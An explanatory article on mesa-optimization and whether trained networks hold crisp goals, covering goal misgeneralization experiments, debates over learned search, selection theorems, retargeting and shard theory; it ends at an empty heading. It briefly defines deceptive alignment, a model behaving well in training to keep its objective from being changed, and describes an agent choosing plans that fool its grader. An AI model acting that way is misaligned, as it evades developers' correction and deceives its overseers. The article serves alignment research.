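# Mesa-optimization, learned search and whether trained networks have crisp goals

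## What mesa-optimization is and what a crisp goal would require

Mesa-optimization occurs when a training process produces a model that is itself an optimizer: while it runs, the model searches for outputs or plans that score well on some objective. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta" because a mesa-optimizer sits one level below the training process, while a meta-optimizer sits one level above it. They worried that the objective used in the model's own search might differ from the one developers chose for training, because nobody chooses the search's objective.

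*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, still explains the problem in these terms. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training tends to produce such models. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) presents a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban as an example, but treats the question as unresolved for modern AI agents. Researchers also disagree about whether such a model would hold its goal in a distinct, stable form that they could find and perhaps replace.

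### Training as a search, and models that search

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers pick a score, such as prediction error or reward in a game, and run an algorithm, usually gradient descent, that repeatedly changes the parameters in small steps to improve the score. This algorithm, which searches the space of possible parameter settings, is called the base optimizer, and the score is called the base objective.

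Most systems produced by a search do not search themselves. To distinguish those that do, Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of options (outputs, policies, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent fits this definition, and so does a planning program that compares routes and returns the shortest. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that meets the definition. The term refers to the whole network, not to a small agent inside it.

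The definition depends on internal structure, not behavior. A bottle cap runs no algorithm; a designer found it by searching among possible stoppers. But it keeps water in a bottle very reliably, so an observer who looked only at results might credit it with the objective of retaining water. The example appeared earlier in Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, which credits it to Abram Demski and adds a harder case. It seems wrong to call Filan's liver an optimizer of Filan's bank balance, even though Filan would earn less if the liver worked very differently, and it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would raise the balance much.

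Mesa-optimization is defined by a model's internals, even though the harm comes from its behavior. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger argued that internals matter because behavior in training does not fully determine behavior afterwards. A model that searches for ways to meet an objective and a model that relies on heuristics (learned shortcuts that suggest or rate actions without a full search) can produce the same results throughout training, then behave differently in an unfamiliar situation.

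This choice makes the definition hard to apply. Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and that any given model is hard to classify because researchers have limited ability to interpret networks. Filan, in a later review of the bottle-cap post, knew of no definition that would let someone tell from a system's mechanism whether it is an optimizer.

### Base objective, mesa-objective and behavior

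The mesa-objective is the objective that a mesa-optimizer uses in its own search. Hubinger and colleagues relate it to the base objective with a pair of formulas, for the idealized case of a model that finds the best possible policy by its own lights:

θ* = argmax_θ E[ O_base(π_θ) ], where π_θ = argmax_π E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]

Here θ is the parameters and π_θ is the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that a model with those parameters follows. The formula on the left describes training, which selects the parameters whose policy earns the highest expected score on the base objective. The formula on the right describes the model, which adopts whatever policy does best on the mesa-objective that its parameters encode. The mesa-objective affects the score on the base objective only through the policy, so training can select any mesa-objective that leads to the right behavior.

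Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, that nothing else turns it on, and that the base objective counts only lamplight. A model that maximizes button presses and a model that maximizes lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. They will get the same score on the base objective, so the score gives no basis for selecting one over the other in training.

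Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioral objective, which is the objective a system's behavior appears to optimize, whatever happens inside it. In principle, an observer could recover it through perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior. Everything has a behavioral objective in a trivial sense, since even a bottle cap perfectly optimizes for behaving like a bottle cap. OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, is a less trivial example. Hubinger told AXRP that these agents plainly behaved as if trying to win, but probably consisted of many heuristics with no very coherent mesa-objective. The claim about their internals was a guess, because Hubinger had no way to inspect them.

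These terms divide the alignment problem into two parts. Outer alignment is the match between the base objective and what the programmers want, and inner alignment is the match between the mesa-objective and the base objective. A mesa-optimizer is robustly aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective across all the data it may encounter, and pseudo-aligned if they agree on past training data but not elsewhere. Deceptive alignment is a special case of pseudo-alignment in which a model whose objective differs from the base objective behaves well in training so that training will not change its objective.

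The term "inner alignment" has since been used more loosely. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), Hubinger kept it for mesa-optimizers and used "objective robustness" for the wider problem of behavioral objectives that differ from the base objective. By 2025, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger described inner alignment as the problem of ensuring that models do not generalize in misaligned ways. This definition no longer requires any internal search.

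### The red-door maze

The standard illustration of pseudo-alignment is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The base objective gives a reward of 1 if the agent reaches a door and 0 otherwise. An alternative objective would give a reward of 1 for reaching anything red. If the doors are the only red things in the training mazes, the two objectives give the same reward in every training episode, but their rewards differ once the doors are blue and other objects are red.

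| Episode | "Reach a door" | "Reach something red" |
|---|---|---|
| Training maze, agent reaches the red door | 1 | 1 |
| Training maze, agent reaches nothing | 0 | 0 |
| New maze, agent reaches the blue door | 1 | 0 |
| New maze, agent reaches a red object that is not a door | 0 | 1 |

*Utility ≠ Reward* (Mikulik, 2019), an informal companion to the paper by one of its co-authors, lists three things the agent might do in the new mazes. It might go to the blue doors, it might fail by twitching or walking into walls, or it might competently find the red object every time. The third outcome is the one that worries Mikulik, because the agent's skill has carried over to the new mazes but the intended objective has not. Mikulik also points out that a trained policy ordinarily chooses each action without access to the reward. The reward only alters the policy between actions, so it cannot itself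 be what the policy pursues.

A version of this happens in practice. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). Accidental contact would not explain a rate that high, because in a follow-up, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent on its way to a yellow line stepped on an invisible object only about 20% of the time.

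Neither result shows that the agent searches. Barnett's *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* describes a maze in which an agent needs keys to open chests but earns reward only for opening chests. A simple network could follow the walls until a key came into view and then head for the key. It would be pursuing the wrong thing without comparing any plans. Langosco and colleagues built this maze and trained an agent in it with twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the ratio, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys earned it nothing.

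Hubinger and colleagues draw an analogy with biological evolution, which selected organisms for genetic fitness and produced human brains that plan and pursue their own goals. People who decide not to have children may be achieving their goals even though they do badly by evolution's criterion. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they "do not expect our analogy to live up to intense scrutiny". Hubinger later told the podcast AXRP that it is easy to go astray by thinking too much about humans, who are not machine learning models and are not a central example of mesa-optimization.

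### Search, slot and control

A crisp goal is a single, definite objective that a network represents separately from the skills it uses to pursue it, and that stays the same across contexts. Concluding that a network has a crisp goal because it searches conflates three claims, labeled here SEARCH, SLOT and CONTROL, and a network could satisfy one without satisfying the next.

SEARCH is the claim that the network constructs or compares plans when it runs. This is true of a network that works out two routes through a maze and takes the shorter one, but not of a network that maps each view of the maze directly to a left or right turn.

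SLOT is the claim that the search takes its goal as a separable input, so the same abilities can serve a different goal if that input changes. *AGI will have learnt utility functions* describes the extreme version, in which an agent resembles AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent. The agent's planner and utility function (which scores outcomes) are fully independent modules, and a designer can combine any planner with any utility function as long as the inputs and outputs fit.

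A chess-playing network could have SEARCH without SLOT. The strongest chess programs at the time of the 2019 paper combined a hand-coded tree search with learned heuristics. Suppose a network has learned to do all of this internally. It looks ahead along possible lines of play, using learned shortcuts to choose which moves to consider and a learned sense of position to rate where each line ends. Both developed through training to win. If someone wanted the network to march its king to the far side of the board as fast as possible, there would be nowhere to enter the new goal. The shortcuts would rarely suggest the relevant moves, and the ratings would track the chances of winning rather than the king's progress. A developer could retrain those parts, but that would mean building a new competence, since training to win shaped every part of the old one.

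CONTROL is the claim that one fixed goal in the slot governs behavior across contexts, including new ones. A car's route planner has SLOT without CONTROL. It uses the same knowledge of the roads to search for a route to any destination it is given, but that destination might be a school in the morning and an airport at noon. An engineer who opened the device and read "airport" would learn where the car was heading but almost nothing about where it would go next week. Hubinger made a similar point on AXRP about a person who plans the year ahead and later plans moves in a game of go. The person uses the same machinery for both, so this is one optimizer "optimizing for different things at different points". A trained network might work this way, with its goal depending on the situation.

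An agent pursues a terminal goal, such as proving a conjecture, for its own sake. It pursues an instrumental goal, such as reading up on the field the proof requires, because doing so serves another goal. CONTROL concerns terminal goals. *Two notions of a goal* applies the distinction only to agents that plan in terms of ends and means.

Hubinger and colleagues get from SEARCH to something like CONTROL by assumption, and they admit it. A footnote explains that their ultimate worry is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective, and that they assume search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives. They think this reasonable, but add that it is unclear whether search is necessary for coherent objectives and whether it is sufficient. The route planner is a reason to doubt that it is sufficient. For the other doubt there is the guided missile, which Demski discusses in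 *Selection vs Control*, a reply to the paper. Such a missile may track its target with a simple model of the world and steer by fixed formulas, comparing no plans at all, and yet it holds to one target through a great many disturbances. Demski objected that the 2019 definition shuts out systems like this, along with thermostats and plants. (Demski's "control" means steering of this kind and is unrelated to CONTROL as defined above.)

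In the discussion under Barnett's post, Mikulik was happy to drop one part of the original framing, the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but kept the claim that an agent's goals generally differ from the reward that selected it. The remaining claim is easier to defend but less useful to researchers. Barnett argued that a technique for extracting a network's objective becomes very difficult to use if the network has no explicit objective inside it.

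Even if a network stored its goal in a clean slot, the slot's contents could be understood only together with the process that uses them. Filan gave Hubinger the example of a badly written program in which a variable called "my_utility" holds the length of a path and a function called "my_maximizer" actually minimizes. Anyone who went by the labels would conclude that the program looks for long paths, when it finds the shortest.

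Behavior can at least test whether an agent's preferences are consistent outside training, as CONTROL would lead one to expect. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek objects of a given color and shape, most of them in two stages with a different goal in each. They then tested every agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 different pairs. A single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the pairs held back from the fitting. The agents therefore ranked objects fairly consistently in situations that training never covered. This does not require a slot, because separate learned preferences for redness and for crosses, added together, would also produce a stable ranking. Agents also continued to value features of their first goal after the second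 stage of training, even when the second goal lacked those features. If a network kept its goal in one slot and retraining overwrote the contents, the old preference should have disappeared.

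## Why training might produce general internal search

The case for expecting internal search starts from the question of when actions are worked out. Training can work out good actions in advance and store them in a network's parameters as heuristics, or the trained network can work out an action when it meets a particular situation. Hubinger and colleagues asked which tasks would favor the second approach.

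Hubinger and colleagues measured optimization in bits. Each bit halves the remaining options, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Reaching a given level of performance requires some minimum number of bits, and training and the trained network can each supply part of the total. In tic-tac-toe, training can supply all of them, because a few simple rules give perfect play. Hubinger and colleagues thought that training supplied most of the bits for many models in 2019, since developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it.

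### Diverse environments

For more varied tasks, Hubinger and colleagues offered a toy model. Suppose an environment comes in N different instances, each of which requires a completely different policy. Training has P bits of optimization power to apply, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Let x be the number of bits that the network's own search contributes in each instance, and let f(x) be the number of bits that training must use up to produce a network that can search that well. The remainder, P − f(x), goes into tuning the network's policy directly, and training has to divide it among the N instances. The best amount of search is then

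x* = argmax_x [ (P − f(x))/N + x ], subject to f(x) ≤ P

The tuning term shrinks as N grows, but the search term does not, because the network can apply its whole search to each instance.

Hubinger and colleagues left f unspecified. As an example, let P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², so that doubling the strength of the search quadruples how much of P it takes to build. The expression is then largest at x = N/2, until x reaches its limit of 100, where building the search uses all of P.

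| Instances (N) | Best x | Tuning per instance (bits) | Total per instance (bits) | Share from search | Total with no search (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 0.5% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 40% | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% | 50 |

With ten instances, search is hardly worth having. With 200, it doubles the total.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that instances share no usable structure. A chess player who learns to protect the queen can use that lesson in a vast number of positions, so training does not have to divide its effort among them. If N counts only situations with nothing useful in common, it may be small even in an environment that looks varied. Hubinger and colleagues concede that N is vague, because one can divide an environment into instances at several levels.

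The model also assumes that f does not depend on N. The paper justifies this on the grounds that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same wherever it runs, though it acknowledges that this is only approximately true. The assumption is less plausible if f has to cover everything a search needs, because a planner must predict where its candidate plans would lead, and a more varied environment takes more knowledge to predict.

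Finally, the formula counts the optimization that training uses to build the search, but not the computation the network uses to run it, apart from a footnote that limited computation puts some ceiling on x. In a real network, computation used to compare plans is unavailable for anything else.

Hubinger and colleagues also described how learning to predict people could produce search, a route that does not depend on diversity. People plan, so a network that predicts them may need a process that resembles human planning, and it could reuse that process to choose its own outputs. Training on text and other data that people produce might encourage such planning even if nobody asks the network to model a person.

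### Compression and the cost of running a search

Training might also produce search because it tends to favor simpler models, and a search procedure can be much shorter to describe than the policy it yields. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a network that must output a path through one long, complicated maze. A list of every turn would be long, while an algorithm for solving any maze is fairly short. If the pressure toward short descriptions is strong enough, training on that single maze could produce a network that solves all mazes. The toy model gives no reason to expect this, since it predicts almost no search when N = 1. Compression also requires some regularity, which is absent when a classifier learns random labels.

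Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, objected that description length ignores how much computation a program needs. One of the shortest sorting programs is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order. Human programmers favor short programs because their own time is worth more than the computer's, but gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a computation whose size is already fixed. In Vendrov's illustration, a network has 100 kilobytes of working memory and can take at most 50 steps in sequence, each with up to 100 million multiplications and additions. A search would use up part of that budget, and a set of good heuristics might use it better. Vendrov argued that gradient descent selects for short programs too weakly, if at all, to outweigh that disadvantage.

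Hubinger and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They expected a penalty on running time to make mesa-optimizers less likely, because a network that must answer quickly does better with heuristics computed during training. They also speculated that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. They doubted that gradient descent could always reach a search algorithm, because it moves by small improvements and a search may bring no benefit until much of it is in place. For example, a network gains little from proposing plans if it cannot yet rate them. Memory would help, because a recurrent network carries intermediate results from one time step to the next and can therefore spread a search over many steps.

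Vendrov allowed for exceptions. In randomized mazes and other domains with few regularities, heuristics may have no shortcuts to use, so a preference for simplicity could tip training toward search. Evolution may also be a poor guide to gradient descent. Evolution has to specify a brain through a much smaller genome, which favors compact designs, while gradient descent sets each parameter directly.

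### Search that does not list whole plans

Vendrov used "search" to mean evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best. Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, replied that search can be less wasteful than this description suggests. Wentworth defines general-purpose search by its input, a problem or goal from a fairly broad range, and its output, a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal.

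A general search process can narrow the options one constraint at a time instead of generating complete plans and discarding the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store might first decide when to go, because free time is scarce, and choose the store later, because there are stores everywhere. Choosing a time rules out most possible trips at once, without any need to compare complete plans that include routes and parking spaces.

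Heuristics make this efficient, but they also raise a difficulty, because a heuristic that suits one problem may be useless for another. Wentworth's answer is that a general process can produce heuristics as it needs them. The best-understood method is relaxation:

1. Start with a problem that has many constraints, such as a maze with walls.
2. Ignore some of the constraints. Without walls, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line.
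3. Solve the easier problem, which here only takes measuring the straight-line distance.
4. Use that solution to guide work on the original problem, by exploring first the openings that lie closest to the exit.

The algorithm A*, a standard method for finding routes, uses estimates of this kind to decide which partial routes to extend.

A network could also learn heuristics that suit many goals within one environment. Straight-line distance helps in planning most road trips, whatever the destination. A person with little free time can plan a meeting, a workout or a vacation more easily by choosing a time slot first. Wentworth argues that an environment imposes the same constraints on many goals, so heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal.

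The argument from recursion bears most directly on SLOT. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner can find one from Los Angeles to Sacramento and another from Sacramento to Seattle. Each part is a smaller problem of the same kind, so one procedure that takes the start and end points as inputs can solve them all. Encoding that procedure once takes less space than encoding a separate one for each subproblem. Wentworth therefore expects training to favor a search whose goal is an input, and has proposed aligning networks by changing that input. But in this argument the input is a subgoal, which changes every time the procedure calls itself. A network built this way could therefore have SLOT without CONTROL, like the car's route planner.

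Some of the disagreement was about terminology. Vendrov thought it strange to apply "search" to Gauss-Jordan elimination, which computes the solution to a set of linear equations directly. Another commenter objected that the definition seemed to cover lookup tables, and Wentworth answered that it excludes methods that work on only a small number of problems. The definition also affects which networks count as evidence. Wentworth's definition of general-purpose search requires a goal input, so it excludes the chess network described earlier, which has SEARCH without SLOT.

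Vendrov also changed position on the substance, agreeing in a comment under Wentworth's post that relaxation was a strong reason to expect training to select for something like A*, despite the computational overhead. Vendrov accepted the argument from recursion too, but only for recurrent networks, which excluded transformers, the architecture behind most language models. That restriction matters less for language models that write out intermediate steps and read them back before answering, although part of any search then happens in the text, outside the network.

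Vendrov still thought the compression argument was wrong for current methods. Wentworth had argued that training is more likely to find a policy that needs fewer parameters, because the other parameters are free to vary and the policy therefore occupies more of the space of possible parameter settings. Vendrov replied that gradient descent, at least with the common technique of weight decay, favors parameters with a small L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares), which is not the same as a short description. Vendrov also argued that if so many parameters were free, developers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of ten or more. In 2022, Vendrov estimated that they could shrink models by about a factor of two before performance fell dramatically.

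Lucius Bushnaq, replying to Vendrov, thought that a factor of two was already a lot. The free directions in parameter space might also be combinations of parameters, so no individual parameter could be deleted. Bushnaq had some mathematics suggesting that networks with fewer and smaller independent features occupy broader regions of low loss. This resembles a bias toward low complexity, but Bushnaq was not sure that it matched description length. Vendrov said that a rough equivalence between the two would be a crux. Without that equivalence, relaxation and recursion explain how a search could be efficient enough to compete with heuristics, but not why gradient descent would favor search when heuristics perform equally well.

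### Selection theorems and the structure of agents

A different approach is to prove that good performance requires a certain kind of internal structure. *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) proposed a research program to find such results. A selection theorem identifies which kinds of agent a process such as evolution or machine learning will favor in a broad class of environments. Wentworth wants these theorems to describe an agent's components (such as its goals and world model), what passes between them, and how they relate to the physical system that implements them.

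The best-known examples are coherence theorems. Roughly, they imply that a system either behaves as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function or wastes resources. Wentworth finds them inadequate partly because they assume a set of bets with predefined outcomes, while human goals seem to concern things in a person's model of the world. The theorems also describe only behavior, and an agent can act as if it maximizes a utility function without storing one anywhere.

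Wentworth had already found that changing the assumptions could change the kind of goal that emerges. *Why Subagents?* (2019) considers agents with incomplete preferences, which do not rank every pair of options. For example, an agent might keep anchovy pizza when it has anchovy and mushroom pizza when it has mushroom. Because it never trades one for the other, nobody can drain its money through a cycle of trades. No single utility function over toppings explains both refusals as strict preferences, but two functions do if one ranks anchovy higher, the other ranks mushroom higher, and the agent accepts no change that lowers either utility. The agent's goal is then Pareto optimality across the two functions.

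Wentworth retracted part of this argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), arguing that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies and that an agent with them could do better by committing in advance to more complete ones. Critics dispute that the agent would be better off by its own standards. Either way, the argument is about how an agent trades, and it is very little evidence about the agent's internal architecture.

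In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth (2022) describes a theorem about architecture that would show that if a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of outcomes, it very probably contains a world model and a search process, each largely isolated from the rest of the system. The search process would interact with the rest only by taking in a goal and returning a plan, so a proof would establish something close to SLOT. Wentworth would not count a proof that the system only behaves as if it had this structure. Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a precise statement of the theorem with a proof or disproof.

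Alex Flint replied with a way to turn an agent with separate modules into one without them. The new agent starts with any plan and samples many possible models of the world. It scores each model by how well it fits the evidence, then adjusts the plan slightly to do better in each, giving more weight to models with higher scores. Repeating this should lead to the same plan the original agent would have found, but the new agent never stores an overall picture of the world. It generally needs more computation than the original, and Flint thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to keep modeling and planning separate. Limited computation, which is a reason against search in Vendrov's argument, might then be a reason to expect modular structure.

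In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) tried to make the question mathematically precise. In this setup, every policy in a class of policies runs in every environment in a class of environments, and a filter keeps the policies that perform well. The environments must be hard enough for this to be informative, since a policy that follows the left-hand wall will solve any maze without loops. Lookup tables can still pass, but a limit on description length would remove most of them because a table needs a row for every possible sequence of observations.

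Altair hoped to find a function that takes a policy's length, running time and performance and returns a minimum amount of agent structure, meaning a world model, a planning module and a representation of values. Altair did not yet consider this even a conjecture, because most of the terms were undefined. Vendrov's objection also applies to the limit on description length, since such a theorem would cover trained networks only if training favored short policies. Altair's alternative is to require good performance in a wider range of environments than a lookup table of fixed size could cover.

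Researchers have since proved theorems about world models. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that receive a goal along with the history of events and then choose an action. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, and the agent's chance of achieving any such goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and the agent observes it fully. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P in the environment, with an error of at most

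|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.3, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose that pushing a stiff door opens it 30% of the time. The agent must commit at the start either to opening the door at most r times in 99 pushes or to opening it more than r times. A perfect agent will choose "more than r" when r is well below 30 and "at most r" when r is well above it. An observer can work out the probability from the value of r at which the agent switches, without seeing the door. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes don't need to know the transition probabilities, and Richens and colleagues prove that these agents' policies may contain no information about them.

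This result is about information in the policy and holds for any architecture, even an enormous lookup table that lists the right action for every history and goal. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan, so the theorem does not establish SEARCH. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* measures this kind of information directly.

 

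According to that paper (2026), an optimal reward-maximizing policy contains n log m bits of information, where n is the number of states and m the number of available actions. The paper explicitly does not address the agent's internal structure.

Newer theorems relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and cannot observe everything. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent performs well on average, and proves that agents with partial observations need memory. Suppose an agent's memory is the same after two different histories, but a certain bet has at least a 75% chance of winning after one and at most a 25% chance after the other. The agent must bet the same way in both cases, so it will do badly in at least one.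 If such cases make up 30% of a test, the agent's average success must fall at least 10% short of the best possible.

Nayebi also proves that an agent's memory must preserve the distinctions that matter for each group of tasks the agent does well on. Nayebi calls this informational modularity, but it does not require physically separate modules.

None of these theorems proves that a network contains a goal slot. Richens and colleagues and Nayebi both assume an agent that receives its goal as an input, so they assume the separation between goal and agent. A network's input can affect every later computation without a separate search process reading it. The theorems also don't show what an agent would pursue if nobody supplied a goal.

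## Whether goals can be separated from search, and the shard theory alternative

If a trained network searches over plans, researchers might be able to align it by changing what it searches for. Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), which assumes very good tools for reading a network's internals. Researchers would use these tools to:

1. Find the network's own concept of the desired target, such as what its user intends.
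2. Find its search process.
3. Point the search at that concept, by rewiring the process or setting its input.

This is called retargeting the search, and it depends on two assumptions. The first is the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly that a network will learn many of the same concepts that people use. The second is that training produces a general search process whose goal can change (SEARCH and SLOT together). If both hold, researchers can set the mesa-objective directly, and the inner alignment problem disappears.

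Researchers who could retarget a network's search would still have to choose the target. Wentworth guessed that a network's concepts could express "user intention" more easily than "human values". He thought the method was too fragile for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. Researchers would probably also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it was only partly formed.

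### The outermost call

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, doubted in the comments that retargeting would work. He argued that a network with limited computation might compare ten plans, or a million, but most of the work would go into generating good candidates. Changing the rule for choosing among them would achieve little if heuristics for the old goal had generated them all. Wentworth replied that a general search can generate heuristics for each new goal, through relaxation. Shah described two architectures to clarify where he and Wentworth disagreed.

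In one architecture, search is a subroutine. The network generates a useful subgoal, turns it into a search problem, calls the subroutine and acts on the result. The subroutine has SLOT but no obvious CONTROL, and Shah could not see what the system's mesa-objective would be, because another part of the network sets a different goal for each search. In the other architecture, the whole system is a single search for plans that score well on one goal. This system has a mesa-objective and CONTROL, but it lacks SLOT. Its goal never changes, so gradient descent would fill the search with heuristics that suit only that goal.

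Wentworth meant a search subroutine that calls itself on smaller problems. Researchers would retarget only the "outermost call", and the network would remain free to set its own subgoals below it. Shah accepted that a network could work this way, but still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training, with search playing a minor role. Wentworth's answer also leaves open Shah's question of why gradient descent would not already have made reward the top-level goal, if fixing a goal there would not cripple the network.

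They also disagreed about whether someone with the right tools could retarget an adult human. Wentworth thought so, and gave the example of a colleague whose recent tasks included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, resolving neighbors' complaints about a party and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Someone who can take on such varied tasks has something like SLOT. But Wentworth said that most people rarely use this ability and mostly act out of habit, and that a person with one hardwired target would be very different from a normal human. On this account people lack CONTROL, and researchers would have to create it by finding whatever normally sets the outermost goal and disconnecting it.

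The outermost call corresponds to a terminal goal, and the calls below it to instrumental goals. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that the two kinds of goal also differ in content. Someone who cares about nothing except baking a chocolate cake will not mind if the oven melts once the cake is done. But while that person is getting cocoa powder for the cake, a melted oven or broken eggs would be a problem. An instrumental goal therefore comes with unstated constraints against making other subgoals harder. If researchers copied "get cocoa powder" from an inner call to the outermost one, they would lose those constraints.

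Wentworth and Lorell then question whether a mind needs a terminal goal at all. A restaurant chef baking a cake for one customer does not know what the next customers will order, so the chef avoids wasting ingredients and keeps the kitchen usable for the other chefs. A general-purpose mind must handle goals like this anyway, and its top-level goals could be of the same kind. They suggest this as a way to build safer AI and do not predict that ordinary training will produce it. But if such a mind is possible, an outermost call need not contain a terminal goal. *Managed vs Unmanaged Agency* replaces the distinction with one of degree, in which a subagent looks more like an instrument the more closely a larger agent manages it.

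### What retargeting would do to Stockfish

Another commenter on Wentworth's proposal considered the chess engine Stockfish. It combines a search with heuristics for judging which moves are likely to win, and it can use endgame tables, which give the result of perfect play in positions with few pieces. If engineers gave it the goal of keeping as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but the tables would no longer help and the heuristics would favor the wrong moves. The commenter thought that finding equally good heuristics for keeping pawns would probably take a separate learning process.

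Stockfish's search could accept a new goal, unlike the chess network described earlier, but Stockfish would pursue that goal badly. SLOT is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on how much of a system's skill carries over to a new goal. In chess, knowledge of how the pieces move would carry over, while knowledge of what a winning position looks like mostly would not. On Wentworth's view, most heuristics would carry over.

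The commenter expected goal-specific heuristics to make a system many times faster, and therefore thought a retargeted AI would fall far behind specialized rivals. Another participant replied that an AI could pursue human values inefficiently and still do well enough if researchers retargeted all the relevant systems.

### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed shard theory as an account of human values and later applied it to AI. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research center where Turner was a postdoc, describes values as context-dependent influences on decisions, formed by reinforcement. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or to tell a joke. Over time this produces a "friendship shard", which affects decisions when friends are relevant.

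In a neural network, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner compares a loss function to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue it carves. If developers reward an agent for putting away trash, training reinforces whatever computations made it do so, but the agent need not adopt the reward as its goal.

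Pope and Turner describe how planning could develop from this. A baby first learns to grab juice it can see. Once it has a rough model of the room, reward also strengthens turning around to find juice behind it. Later it learns to plan, and the juice shard "bids" for plans that the baby's world model predicts will lead to juice. The planner has to settle on one course of action, because a baby that kept turning back and forth between the juice and a friendly adult would reach neither. In another of Turner's examples, a candy shard contains a reflex to grab visible candy and a rule that makes getting candy the planner's subgoal when the person is hungry and could get some.

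Under shard theory, therefore, SEARCH holds, and a planner that takes subgoals from shards may also have SLOT. CONTROL does not hold, because different shards set the planner's goals in different contexts and no fixed objective determines those goals. In Shah's first architecture, the shards would be the part that decides what to search for. Researchers could overwrite the current subgoal, but the shards would soon supply another.

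The theory is hard to test in this form. Leon Lang agreed in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* that reinforcement learning produces shards as Pope and Turner define them. But for policy-gradient training, which makes rewarded actions more likely, Lang found the definition so broad that he had difficulty deriving surprising predictions from it. Beren Millidge wrote in *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) that he knew of almost no studies of the internals of reasonably large networks trained this way, and so had little evidence on whether shards form separate circuits. Turner later looked for shards in a maze-solving network.

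### Caring about diamonds or about grades

Turner also objects to training an agent to seek high evaluations of its plans. Suppose developers want an AI to make diamonds, so they build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce and train the AI to find the plans with the highest grades. If they succeed, its goal will be high grades, and it will choose a plan that fools the grader over one that makes diamonds whenever the fooled grader gives a higher grade. Turner was 95% confident that any such grader would have flaws of this kind, because the number of possible plans is enormous and a superintelligent agent would be looking for errors.

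An agent that cares about diamonds bases its decisions on diamonds. For example, it might have a learned rule that makes it more likely to adopt the subgoal of reaching a diamond whenever one is nearby. It can still rate its plans, as people do when they choose how to spend an evening. But those people want to have fun, and a highly rated plan is only a means to that.

This distinction is clear when the grader is a separate system. It is harder to draw inside a planner, because comparing plans requires estimating how they will turn out, and a powerful search could exploit errors in those estimates too. Turner answers that an agent does not have to search for the highest possible estimate. Lang noted that some systems, including the game-playing program MuZero, do search for actions with high predicted value. However, MuZero's designers built the search in, so it provides little evidence about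 whether training would produce an internal grader on its own.

Lang also thought that Turner's criticism does not easily apply to retargeting, which replaces the reward function with a concept the network has learned. Whether it applies depends on how researchers connect the concept to the search. If the search ranked plans by how strongly they activated the network's diamond concept, the AI would have a reason to look for plans that activated the concept without producing diamonds.

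### Goal slots and the hospital planner

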